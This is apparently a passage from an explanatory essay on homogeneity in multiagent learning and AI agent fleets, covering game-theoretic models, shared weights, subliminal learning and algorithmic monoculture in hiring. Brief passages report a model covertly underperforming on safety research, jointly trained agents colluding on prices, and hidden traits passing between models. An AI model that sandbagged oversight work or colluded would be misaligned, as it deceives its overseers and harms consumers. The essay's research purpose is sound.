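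This matters for predictions about the whole population. In one of the 2022 simulations, agents with varied starting estimates chose between two products that become more valuable as more people use them. An older equation that tracks only policies predicted that everyone would soon choose the first product, but in all 100 runs the agents ended up with the second.

Random opponents are a more lasting source of differences. *Modelling the Dynamics of Multiagent Q-Learning in Repeated Symmetric Games* (Hu, Leung and Leung, 2019) has each agent play several randomly chosen opponents per round. Its equations replace those opponents with the population's average policy, which removes the randomness of matching. With real draws and a fixed α, that randomness never averages out. If an action's payoff in a single match has a standard deviation of 1, then at the paper's settings of α = 0.1 and λ =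 2, the estimate of an agent that meets one opponent per round keeps fluctuating by about 0.23. That is enough to shift a 50% chance of choosing the action by about 11 percentage points. With 50 opponents, the smaller of the two numbers simulated in the paper, the shift is less than two points.

Hu, Soh and Piliouras wrote that earlier studies of Cross learning and Q-learning had either proved or shown numerically that heterogeneity generally persists. But the main results of the 2019 and 2022 papers are curves of average estimates, average policies and population shares, which can't show whether differences between agents last. The 2020 paper, for example, found that Q-learners in the public goods game settle at about 70% defection. That average would be the same whether every agent defected 70% of the time or 70% of the agents always defected. The equation above implies that every agent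 ends up defecting about 70% of the time.

### Agents who differ permanently

So far the agents have differed only in their histories and, in the congestion game, their learning rates. Differences in their payoffs or in λ would make their policies permanently different, for the reasons given in the previous section.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, defecting earns 2p more than cooperating when a share p of the population cooperates. Suppose half the agents have λ = 1 and the other half λ = 10. They settle where

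$$p = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\exp(2p)} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\exp(20p)}$$

which gives p ≈ 0.21. The agents with λ = 1 cooperate 40% of the time and those with λ = 10 less than 2% of the time. Everyone agrees that defecting pays about 0.41 more.

This is a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) with heterogeneous agents. *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality* (Golman, 2011) proves that if a researcher fits a single λ to such a population in a symmetric game with two actions, the fitted value is always below the agents' true average, unless all the agents have the same λ or the actions have equal payoffs. The bias disappears as the payoff difference approaches zero, and for large differences the fitted value is at most the geometric mean of the true values. The true average in this example is 5.5, and the table shows the λ that would be fitted to the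 same agents in games with different payoff differences.

| Lead of the better action | Share of choices that go to the worse action | Single λ that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 43% | 5.4 |
| 0.41 (the prisoner's dilemma) | 21% | 3.2 |
| 2 | 6% | 1.4 |

A researcher who fitted a single λ of 3.2 to the prisoner's dilemma and used it to predict choices when the lead is 2 would expect about one mistake in 660 choices. The real rate is about one in 17, because the agents with λ = 1 make nearly all the mistakes and a single λ doesn't show that they differ from the rest.

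In a companion paper, *Quantal Response Equilibria with Heterogeneous Agents*, Golman considered a better summary, a representative agent whose choice probabilities are the population's average for every possible set of payoffs. Such an agent exists for all but one unusual kind of population, and it correctly predicts the population's total choices in any game. But if the real agents have different values of λ, the representative agent doesn't choose by a softmax. Its errors also usually can't be modelled as independent, identically distributed noise on each action's payoff, even if the real agents' errors arise that way.

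The representative agent is also a misleading model of individuals. In the example, it cooperates 21% of the time, which no real agent does. Over ten rounds, it would have a 10% chance of never cooperating, but about 43% of the real agents would never cooperate.

A population can settle even when its agents differ permanently. In *Evolutionary dynamics in heterogeneous populations*, Zusai (2019) allowed for any distribution of payoffs and decision rules across agents and proved that an equilibrium exists under fairly general conditions. He also showed that in potential games, a wide range of learning processes lead to stable equilibria in which different types of agents choose differently.

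*On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for an idealized form of Q-learning in which each agent has its own payoffs and its own exploration rate, equal to 1/λ. The agents converge to a single QRE if each agent's exploration rate is greater than its number of neighbours multiplied by the largest change in its payoffs that one neighbour can cause by switching actions. This condition doesn't depend on the total number of agents, so a ring in which each agent has two neighbours can grow indefinitely and still converge, without its agents ever sharing a policy.

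The learning rule can also affect how diverse a population is. *Sociodynamics of Reinforcement Learning* (Bouteiller et al., 2026) simulated populations of 200,000 independent learners and found less diversity in rock-paper-scissors when the agents took into account that their opponents were learning too.

### When temporary diversity decides the outcome

Even if a population does become uniform, its early differences can determine what everyone ends up doing. Hu, Soh and Piliouras demonstrated this with smooth fictitious play, the belief-based rule for which they had proved that differences always vanish. Two populations play a stag hunt with these payoffs to the row player:

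| | Opponent hunts hare | Opponent hunts stag |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt hare | 1 | 2 |
| Hunt stag | 0 | 4 |

Everyone does best if both sides hunt stag, but hare is the safer choice. If an agent believes that its opponents hunt stag with probability μ, its expected payoff is 4μ for stag and 1 + μ for hare, so stag is better only if μ is above one third.

In the experiment, the average starting belief was always 0.3, just under that threshold. Both populations ended up hunting hare when the agents' starting beliefs were close together, and stag when they were widely spread. Simulations with individual agents matched the equations' predictions. In solutions of approximate equations for many other starting averages, a larger spread widened the range from which the populations reached the better equilibrium.

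A calculation with λ = 10 shows how this can happen. If every agent expects the other side to hunt stag 30% of the time, stag looks slightly worse and each agent hunts it 27% of the time. Agents on both sides see less stag hunting than they expected and become more pessimistic, until almost nobody hunts stag. If instead half the agents expect 10% and half expect 50%, the pessimists almost never hunt stag and the optimists almost always do. The overall rate is then about 50%, well above the average expectation of 30%, so beliefs rise. By the time the two groups agree, their expectations are above the tipping point for a uniform population, about 30.6%, and everyone goes on to hunt stag.

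Hu, Soh and Piliouras conclude that diversity helps select highly desirable equilibria. This holds in the cases they tested, but it depends on how initial beliefs are distributed. If everyone starts with a belief of 0.33 at λ = 10, the populations end up hunting stag. If instead 80% of agents believe 0.25 and 20% believe 0.65, the average is still 0.33, but only about 26% of choices are stag. Beliefs then fall and the populations end up hunting hare, because the optimistic 20% don't make up for the 80% who start just below the threshold.

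The 2019 Q-learning paper used the same stag hunt payoffs and also found that different starting estimates led to different patterns of behavior. But its three starting distributions differed in both average and spread, so it can't isolate the effect of diversity as the later experiment does.

### How defenders of convergence can reply

Defenders of the convergence result can accept most of these examples. The stag hunt is consistent with the result because the agents do end up alike, but knowing that they will isn't enough to predict which policy they will adopt.

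Redefining the populations can handle permanent differences. Since a higher λ is equivalent to larger payoffs, the two kinds of agents in the prisoner's dilemma can count as two populations, each of which becomes uniform. This works well if there are a few large groups. But if every agent has slightly different preferences, each becomes a population of one, and convergence within populations is trivial.

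The congestion game is harder to answer because it breaks only one assumption of the 2025 theorem: its agents use totals where smooth regret matchers use averages. Raising λ in proportion to the number of rounds turns smooth regret matching into the rule these agents use. Defenders can reply that λ can grow more slowly. If it grows as √t, the effect of starting differences still fades, as 1/√t, and the agents avoid the permanent shortfall in payoffs that comes with a fixed λ. Uniformity is therefore compatible with learning to play well in the long run, but it requires old differences to lose their influence, which common feedback alone doesn't ensure.

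The theorems make different assumptions, so they don't contradict each other. A modeller chooses whether agents average or add, whether they share a λ, and whether they see the payoffs their other actions would have brought. For any real group of agents, these are empirical questions.

The dispute over Q-learning is already about facts, at least within the models. If everyone who takes an action receives the same payoff, the equations imply that differences between agents vanish once behavior settles. With a fixed learning rate and random opponents, some differences should remain, and they should shrink as agents meet more opponents per round. Simulations like those of 2019 and 2022 could test both predictions by recording the variance across agents as well as the average.

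## The case that AI agents are alike because they are trained together

Each learner described so far keeps its own record and changes its own policy. Copies of a language model share one set of weights, so when the developer changes the weights, every copy changes. If this is why agents are alike, they are alike before any of them learns anything, and a theorem about how different learners become alike explains little of their similarity.

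The variance law still holds for such a fleet, but trivially. If the agents start with identical regrets, σ² = 0, so σ²/t² stays at zero. Two copies with the same instructions, context and memory have the same policy because they are the same function with the same input.

Some risk analysts already attribute correlated failures among AI agents to their common origin rather than to learning. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists six ways in which a group of agents can fail. One is "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models tend to be vulnerable to the same inputs. This requires no learning after deployment. Copies of a model also tend to agree when nothing rewards agreement. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) reports that, without such a reward,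 copies of each of the 16 models tested agreed with one another more often than people did.

### How early the similarity appears

Developers first pretrain a base model to predict text from a very large collection. They then tune it on examples of instructions and good answers, which is called instruction tuning, and usually train it further on preferences or rewards. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, looked for the stage at which a model's answers become repetitive. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts and scored how close the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. After instruction tuning, most prompts already scored above 0.7, and the later stages raised the scores only modestly. Answers to the same prompt share a topic, which alone raises the score, so the small change between stages is more informative than the level of the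 scores.

To find out whether instruction tuning creates the similarity or only reveals it, the researchers tuned a base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none about the five test topics. The tuned model still had a favourite image for four of the five. Adding one example that used the favourite image raised that image's share to between 48% and 92% of answers, depending on the topic. Adding one example with an implausible image, such as time as a sandwich, had no such effect, and the model still described time as a river in 48% of its metaphors about time.

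Experiments by Fortier and colleagues support the conclusion that pretraining leaves a model with strong defaults that a little later training doesn't shift. Every agent built on that model starts with those defaults. Fortier and colleagues also make the stronger claim that instruction tuning can amplify convergence but can't introduce it. Their follow-up weakens the claim that it can't introduce convergence, since a model learned the sandwich metaphor from five to seven repetitions.

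### Pooled experience and shared errors

Developers can also train a model on the pooled experience of many copies, which gives every copy the same policy and makes that policy more accurate. Suppose 1,000 copies each play 20 rounds of the earlier game, in which heads is equally likely to pay 1 more or 1 less than tails. An agent that learned only from its own 20 rounds would typically misjudge the payoff gap by about 0.22. An estimate from all 20,000 rounds would typically be off by about 0.007, which shifts the policy by less than 0.2 percentage points at λ = 1.

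Pooling can't remove an error that is present in every round. Suppose the training signal overvalues heads by 0.5, perhaps because the people who rate the model's answers have a consistent preference for one style. The mean squared error in the estimated gap is the squared bias plus the sampling variance:

$$0.5^2 + \frac{1}{n}$$

The error is 0.30 with n = 20 rounds and still 0.25 with n = 20,000. Every copy now plays heads 62% of the time at λ = 1 and 99% of the time at λ = 10, although the two actions are equally good.

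Agents share this bias because they receive the same signal, whether or not they share weights. A thousand independent regret matchers with payoffs that overvalue heads by 0.5 would also approach 62% heads. They would do better as a group only if their biases differed. If half overvalued heads by 0.5 and half overvalued tails by 0.5, the first half would play heads 62% of the time and the second half 38%, for a population average of 50%.

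Missing data can also produce a shared error. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, studied how likely several models are to all get the same case wrong. In their example, a training sample happens to include nobody from a rare group of qualified applicants. Every model trained on that sample may then reject the group's members, even though all the models are accurate overall.

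Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a certain group, and a model accepts members of that group only if its training sample includes at least one. A sample of 1,000 applicants includes none with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Five models trained on the same sample therefore all fail 37% of the time. If each model has its own sample of 1,000, each still fails 37% of the time, but all five fail at once only 0.7% of the time.

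If the five developers pooled all 5,000 records and trained every model on them, the chance that all five models fail would again be 0.7%, and the rest of the time all five would be right. The harm in this example comes from having less data in total, so it isn't a reason for the developers to keep their data apart. More data of the same kind doesn't help against a biased signal, however, and for that the developers would need a different source.

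Cohen and colleagues also asked when it helps to train again on the same sample. Training usually involves random choices, such as the starting weights. New runs can avoid a failure caused by those choices, but they do little about one caused by the sample. They proved that for a type of learner whose result depends mainly on its random choices and hardly on which sample it gets, the chance that all the runs fail shrinks exponentially with the number of runs. Copies of one trained model don't get this benefit, because they all come from a single run.

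### New versions

A regret matcher's policy changes more slowly over time because each round counts for less than the one before. Updates to a new model version don't have this slowdown, and they can change the policy of every agent in a fleet on the same day.

The spread among agents also changes differently. Under the 2025 theorem it can only fall, but during a switch between versions it rises from zero to a maximum when half the agents have switched, then falls back to zero. If the old version plays heads 50% of the time and the new one 62%, agents differ only while some run the old version and others run the new one. A developer that compared the agents with one another before and after the switch would find no difference either time, even though all of them had changed.

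Because copies of a model share weights, developers often have to deal with problems in the model itself. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The company observed failures that its earlier tests had not caught, and paused access. It then built new tests from those failures, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole runs, and restored limited access. Shared weights carry a risk, but they also allow one round of retraining to correct every copy, whereas independent learners would each have to unlearn a bad habit from their own experience.

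In November 2026, OpenAI described another trait of this kind in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. The problem grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for its results, and an earlier model showed essentially no sign of it. A tendency acquired in training is in the weights, so every copy has it, including copies that have never worked on such a task and any that a company might use to check the others.

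### Whose payoff counts

Shared weights don't by themselves change which policy the agents learn. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, independent learners end up cooperating 34% of the time at λ = 1. A single policy that plays both roles would end up at the same rate if training credited each action only with the payoff of the agent that took it.

Training can instead credit each action with the payoffs of both agents. If the shared policy cooperates with probability p, the average payoff per role is

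$$V(p) = 6p^2 + (2+8)\,p(1-p) + 2(1-p)^2 = 2 + 6p - 2p^2$$

This keeps rising from 2 at p = 0 to 6 at p = 1, so a learner that maximizes it always cooperates. Two independent learners that each cooperate 34% of the time get only about 3.8 each.

The difference arises because only joint credit includes the partner's payoff. When an agent cooperates instead of defecting, it loses 2p on average and its partner gains 6 − 2p. Individual credit is therefore −2p, while joint credit is 6 − 4p, which is positive for every p.

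Full cooperation assumes a learner that doesn't make the random errors built into softmax choice. A softmax policy maximizes expected payoff plus 1/λ times the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness. Adding the same entropy term to the joint payoff gives 91% cooperation at λ = 1. The like-for-like comparison is therefore 34% against 91%, still a very large effect for a change in how payoffs are counted.

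In the 2025 theorem by Hu and colleagues, each agent learns from its own payoff. It calculates its regrets against the average policy of the neighbouring populations, which no single agent can affect. The proof that policies approach a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) therefore doesn't carry over to agents trained for a joint payoff, even if those agents are identical.

A developer of AI agents uses joint credit if it rewards a team of agents when the whole project succeeds, and individual credit if it scores each agent on its own task. Joint credit can harm people outside the team. If the two roles are competing sellers and "cooperate" means keeping prices high, the jointly trained policy is to collude.

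Jointly trained agents can also do badly against outsiders. In the more typical dilemma from the first section, with payoffs of 7, 0, 12 and 4, joint training again leads to full cooperation, and two copies get 7 each when they meet. A copy that meets an outsider who always defects gets 0, but it would have got 4 by defecting.

### Sharing only some components

Companies often use systems that have some parts in common without being identical. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed the component-sharing hypothesis: if decision-makers use the same training data or the same underlying models, more people will get a bad result from all of them. To test it, they compared how often all the systems fail the same person with how often that would happen if the failures were independent:

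$$H = \frac{\text{share of people whom every system fails}}{\text{product of the systems' failure rates}}$$

If two systems each fail 10% of people and their failures are independent, both systems will fail the same 1% of people. If they both fail the same 3% instead, then H = 3% / 1% = 3, and the correlation between their failures is 0.22.

The researchers first trained simple models for several prediction tasks on loan and census records. The models for different tasks either all used the same records or each had its own records from the same source. Error rates were nearly identical in the two set-ups, but failures generally fell on the same people more often when the models shared records. There were exceptions, and the difference shrank in large datasets, where two samples from one source are much alike.

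Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had less predictable effects. Bommasani and colleagues trained systems to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Failures overlapped most among the systems trained from scratch, where the researchers had expected the least overlap. They had expected the most among systems built on CLIP, a model of images and text. They suggest that the systems trained from scratch had learned quirks of the celebrity photographs, and that CLIP's much broader training kept the systems built on it from doing the same.

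Among the systems built on CLIP, those that kept its weights fixed and trained only a final layer overlapped more than those that retrained everything. But in the text experiments, a method that leaves 99.92% of the shared weights unchanged produced about as much overlap as retraining them all, so the number of shared weights is evidently a poor guide to overlap. The experiments also differ from a fleet because each system had a different task, while the copies in a fleet often do the same job.

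Deployed systems offer a more realistic test. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers, all of which used screening algorithms from the vendor pymetrics. Applicants play online games, and a model for each position recommends them or not. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendations. If every position had the average rejection rate of 41.8% and decisions were independent, about 3% would have got none.

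Shared components may explain only part of that excess, because some applicants suit more jobs than others, and even employers with nothing in common would agree to some extent. To address this, Bommasani and colleagues compare the data with an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The rate at which an applicant failed everywhere was close to what we would expect if the employers had decided independently. But the researchers had made the applications equally appealing apart from the traits they were studying, which removes most of the reason for independent employers to agree. The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't show how much of the agreement in the pymetrics data is due to the vendor.

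It is also unclear which component matters. The vendor normally reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so different models score the same person on the same measurements. This reuse alone could make one poor performance count against an applicant at several companies.

Partial sharing had produced correlated decisions, but the models' decisions varied much more than those of copies of one model would have. When pymetrics ran 939 of the applicants through 495 models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them.

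### Models trained on one another's outputs

Developers often train one model on text that another has written, a method called distillation. In the simplest case, the student's probability of an action moves a fixed fraction η of the way towards the teacher's at each step:

$$x_{\text{student}} \leftarrow x_{\text{student}} + \eta\,(x_{\text{teacher}} - x_{\text{student}})$$

With η = 0.1, the gap between student and teacher halves in about seven steps. The equation has no payoff term, so the student copies the teacher's mistakes too. If the teacher plays heads 88% of the time because of some accident in its history, the student also approaches 88%, even if heads and tails have the same payoff. Regret matchers with common feedback instead become alike because new evidence outweighs whatever they started with, so their early mistakes fade.

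Traits can also pass between models through text unrelated to those traits, an effect that Cloud and colleagues named subliminal learning in 2025. In their main experiment, they told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a student model on the numbers, and the student came to prefer owls. The effect was reliable mainly when both models started from the same weights.

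A simplified calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Let d be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the starting weights, which the student still has. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into the resulting change in the outputs. The two models' outputs then differ by Jd. If the student takes one step of gradient descent to reduce the squared difference, with a step size of η, its weights change by ηJᵀJd. The overlap between this change and d is

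$$d\cdot(\eta J^{\top}J d) = \eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the overlap is no longer a square and can be negative. The result doesn't guarantee that the student picks up any particular trait, because the student may move towards the teacher in other respects.

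In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the student acquires a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes a model's behavior in some direction when added to its internal activity. An instruction such as "You love cats" acts on the teacher much like one steering vector, and training on the numbers the teacher writes gives the student a similar one. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. Preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effective steering vector in the model they tested and didn't transfer.

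Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) consider this transfer of traits fragile in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, which would make it matter less for deployed agents. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. The transfer was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the student model's instructions. One student that had learned a preference for wolves mentioned them in 50% of its answers when its instructions matched those used in training, but in only 13% when it had no instructions. Companies give their agents many different instructions, so a trait acquired in this way might often stay hidden.

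Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M. They also tested how much the teacher and student must have in common, using numbers written by teachers with a favourite animal. The table shows the share of runs in which the student preferred that animal more strongly than any student in a control group did. Chance alone would rarely produce more than 6%.

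| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
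| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer through numbers therefore doesn't require a common base, but it is much stronger with one. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability, so transfer may be weaker in practice.

Sharing a base did not consistently increase transfer under another method, in which the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next word. Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models with this method. In 13 of the 30, the student picked up more from the other model than from a teacher built on its own base. A developer that trains a model on probabilities from another company's model could therefore import some of that model's traits, even though the two share no weights.

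Removing every mention of a trait from the training text may not prevent its transfer. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's number sequences with random ones that preserved only how often the teacher used each number. In Pythia, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained, compared with only 5% to 36% in OLMo, where the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt seems to matter more.

A student model can pick up a trait similar to its teacher's instead of the same one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured transfer among 30 favourite colours and found that it occurs within clusters of similar colours. For example, a teacher that prefers emerald may make its student more likely to name a related colour. Several students of one teacher could therefore have similar preferences without having the same policy.

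## The dispute over whether uniform decisions do harm

Identical decisions by agents on a shared model don't necessarily make anyone worse off. But *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that uniformity can do harm even in ordinary conditions. The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a field that contains only one crop, and that analogy covers only the harm uniformity does when something unusual happens.

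### A better algorithm that leaves everyone worse off

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a vendor's algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

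Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Each pair of candidates that a human evaluator's ranking puts in the wrong order halves the probability of that ranking, so the evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time. The algorithm makes slightly fewer errors and ranks the best candidate first 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

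| | Rival uses a human | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.39 | 6.19 |

The firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does, but when both use it, each gets 6.19, slightly less than the 6.21 they would get with two human evaluators.

The loss falls on whichever firm hires second. With the algorithm, the first firm's hire is worth 7.37 on average instead of 7.14, but the second firm's is worth 5.00 instead of 5.27. The second firm's hire is worse partly because a more accurate rival leaves it a weaker pool, and partly because it takes the runner-up from the list its rival used, whereas a fresh ranking might have corrected some of that list's mistakes.

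Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof starts with an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it is indifferent between adopting it and keeping a human evaluator. If both firms use the algorithm, each therefore does only as well as a firm that uses a human against a rival with the algorithm. That firm would do better if its rival also used a human, because the rival would then leave it better candidates. Both firms are therefore better off when both use human evaluators than when both use the algorithm. Making the algorithm very slightly more accurate gives each firm a definite reason to adopt it, but both would still do better if both used human evaluators.

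The effect can be very small. In the example above, it occurs only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Above that range, both firms are better off with the algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan report a loss of about 4% in one case with three candidates. In a case with three firms, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552.

Whether sharing a ranking does harm also depends on the kind of error evaluators make. If they build their rankings by repeated softmax choice, sharing makes no difference. Once the first firm has hired someone, the second firm's hire is a softmax draw from the remaining candidates, whether it uses the first firm's ranking or a new one. With another kind of error and 15 candidates, the second firm can do slightly better with the first firm's ranking than with an equally accurate independent one.

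The two human evaluators in this model already have the same policy, because they draw their rankings from the same distribution. The algorithm does harm by giving both firms the same draw. So a population that converges to one policy, as in the 2025 theorem, is not a monoculture in this sense if its members still draw their actions independently.

In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) bounded the loss for any number of firms and sources of advice. They proved that if no firm wants to change its source, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best possible choice of sources would achieve. Some of the people hired under that best choice would already have been hired by other firms when a given firm's turn came. If they account for at least half of the best choice's total value, the firms have already secured half. Otherwise,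 more than half is still available, and firms could get it by switching sources. Since none wants to switch, they must already be earning at least that much.

The proof assumes that no candidate has negative value and that every source is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If sources can violate the second assumption without limit, as severely biased ones might, the loss can be arbitrarily large.

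### Two firms that read the same evidence

Ballestero and colleagues illustrate the harm from monoculture with a larger labour market. Half of the applicants have high productivity and half have low. Two firms each have enough positions for a quarter of all applicants, and applicants are equally likely to prefer either firm. Each firm's AI agent reads either CVs or cover letters and gives every applicant a score, which is 1 for high productivity or 0 for low, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. CVs and letters are equally informative, but their noise is independent.

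If one agent reads CVs and the other reads letters, 73% of each firm's staff have high productivity, compared with 69% if both read the same documents. The other numbers in this table follow from the same assumptions.

| | Same evidence | Different evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Score needed for an offer | 0.50 | 1.05 |
| Applicants who get an offer from a given firm | 50% | 31% |
| High-productivity applicants who get a job | 69% | 73% |
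| Low-productivity applicants who get a job | 31% | 27% |
| New staff who get the firm they prefer | 100% | 63% |

When both agents read CVs, the firms make offers to the same half of the applicants, and each firm loses half of them to the other. Both firms reject a good applicant whose CV is misleadingly weak. If one agent reads letters instead, that applicant may still get an offer from its firm. Fewer applicants then have two offers, so each firm can fill its positions with fewer offers and be more selective. A weak applicant also gets two chances to be lucky, but the firms' greater selectivity more than offsets this.

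The loss comes entirely from noise that the two firms share. Without noise, both would hire only high-productivity applicants, whichever documents their agents read.

### When every firm rejects the same person

Other critics of monoculture are more concerned about the applicants. They worry about systemic exclusion, which occurs when every decision-maker rejects the same person. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) recounts the case of Kyle Behm, which Cathy O'Neil described in a 2016 book. After a series of rejections, Behm learned that all the firms had used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

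The philosopher Kathleen Creel argues that people in this position could reasonably object to the whole system if a cheap alternative would reduce exclusion instead of moving it to someone else. Her preferred alternative is for firms to randomize some of their decisions.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated this kind of screening with 20 language models and real résumés. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If all firms used one model, they would interview the same quarter and reject the other 75%. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, so these rates don't measure how many people the firms wronged.

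### Agreement that looks like confirmation

Shared errors can also mislead the organization that runs the agents. Reid and colleagues warn that in a monoculture collapse, the agents' agreement can make a wrong answer look reliable. In their hypothetical example, five fraud-detection agents are all fine-tuned from the same base model. Fraudsters find a phrasing that the base model misclassifies, all five agents miss it, and the system reports high confidence that the transactions are legitimate.

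Agreement among agents can mislead an operator who assumes that their errors are independent. Suppose that one transaction in 100 is fraudulent, and that each agent misses 10% of frauds and never raises a false alarm. If five agents miss frauds independently, a transaction that all five pass has about a one in ten million chance of being fraudulent. If they always miss the same frauds, the chance is about one in 1,000, the same as with a single agent. An operator who wrongly assumed independence would therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of about 10,000.

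### Does monoculture exclude more people?

Hedden and Raghavan dispute much of the case against monoculture, although Raghavan co-authored the 2021 result. They consider three groups of objections, concerning exclusion, people's control over their own prospects, and the quality of information. They find the objections about exclusion the least convincing.

Their main reply is that the number of jobs doesn't depend on how firms rank applicants. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one under any system. A person rejected by one firm also won't necessarily be rejected by the others, even if all firms use the same ranking. Once the first firm has hired its top candidate, the runner-up is first in line at the next.

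Hedden and Raghavan argue that, if we know nothing about the algorithms, any given group is equally likely to be shut out whether firms share one algorithm or use 90 different ones. Although one algorithm is more likely to be biased against a disadvantaged group than all 90 are, people can fail to get a job without coming last in every ranking. Someone whom all 90 algorithms rank second will get no job if each firm's top choice is a different person.

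Whether a shared algorithm is more likely than a mixture to exclude a whole group depends on how biased the available algorithms are. If every algorithm ranks some group at the bottom, sharing one is certain to exclude a whole group, while a mixture might not. If no algorithm is that biased, sharing one can't exclude a whole group, but a mixture still could through an unlucky combination of rankings. A shared algorithm may also make discrimination easier to find and correct, because there is only one ranking to examine.

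Another version of the objection is that monoculture gives some people no chance, while a mixture gives nearly everyone some chance. Hedden and Raghavan reply that applicants differ in merit, so fairness may not require giving all of them a chance. Even if chances should be proportional to merit, certain outcomes can be closer to that ideal than a lottery. For example, if two people should have chances of 90% and 10%, giving them 100% and 0% is closer than giving them 50% each.

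They also doubt that monoculture would leave the same people unemployed year after year. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C. If both rankings are reversed the next year, B still has no job. If the firms shared a ranking, the candidate ranked last would miss out, so a change in who came last would change who was left without a job.

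These arguments are strong where the number of places is fixed and each person can take only one, but they do not cover the many AI agent tasks that have no quota. If every copy of a model gives the same patient bad advice, or wrongly blocks the same customer's payment, the error does not free a place for anyone else. Using different models could then reduce the number of people who get a bad outcome from every system. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge this limit with the example of film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor. They leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

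Using the same evidence also changes who misses out, even though the total stays fixed. In Ballestero and colleagues' example, half of the applicants get no job either way, but 31% of the high-productivity applicants get none when both firms use the same evidence, compared with 27% when they use different evidence.

### What applicants gain

The fixed-jobs argument comes from *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023), which also found that applicants can benefit from a shared algorithm. In its model of a large market, firms agree about what makes a good applicant but see only noisy scores, and applicants have their own preferences among firms. If the firms share a score, anyone who gets an offer gets one from every firm, so everyone who finds a job works at their first choice, whereas with separate scores they often have to settle for a firm they like less.

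Firms do better with separate scores. An applicant then gets a job if their highest score is good enough, and with many firms the highest score predicts ability very well. For example, if 25 firms each add noise between −0.5 and 0.5, everyone's highest score is about 0.46 above their true value, so the best applicants still rank highest. This works only if extreme errors are rare. Hedden and Raghavan cite later work by Peng and Garg showing that if huge errors are common enough, hiring approaches a random draw as the number of firms grows.

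Individual applicants can gain or lose when firms share a score. Peng and Garg simulated a market with 25 firms and 500 jobs for 1,000 applicants whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Under a shared score, an applicant at the 80th percentile has about an 80% chance of a job, and any job they get is their first choice. With separate scores, the same applicant is almost certain to find a job but has only a 34% chance of getting their first choice. Which is better for them depends on how much they fear unemployment. An applicant at the 30th percentile has a 30% chance of a job under the shared score and practically none with separate scores.

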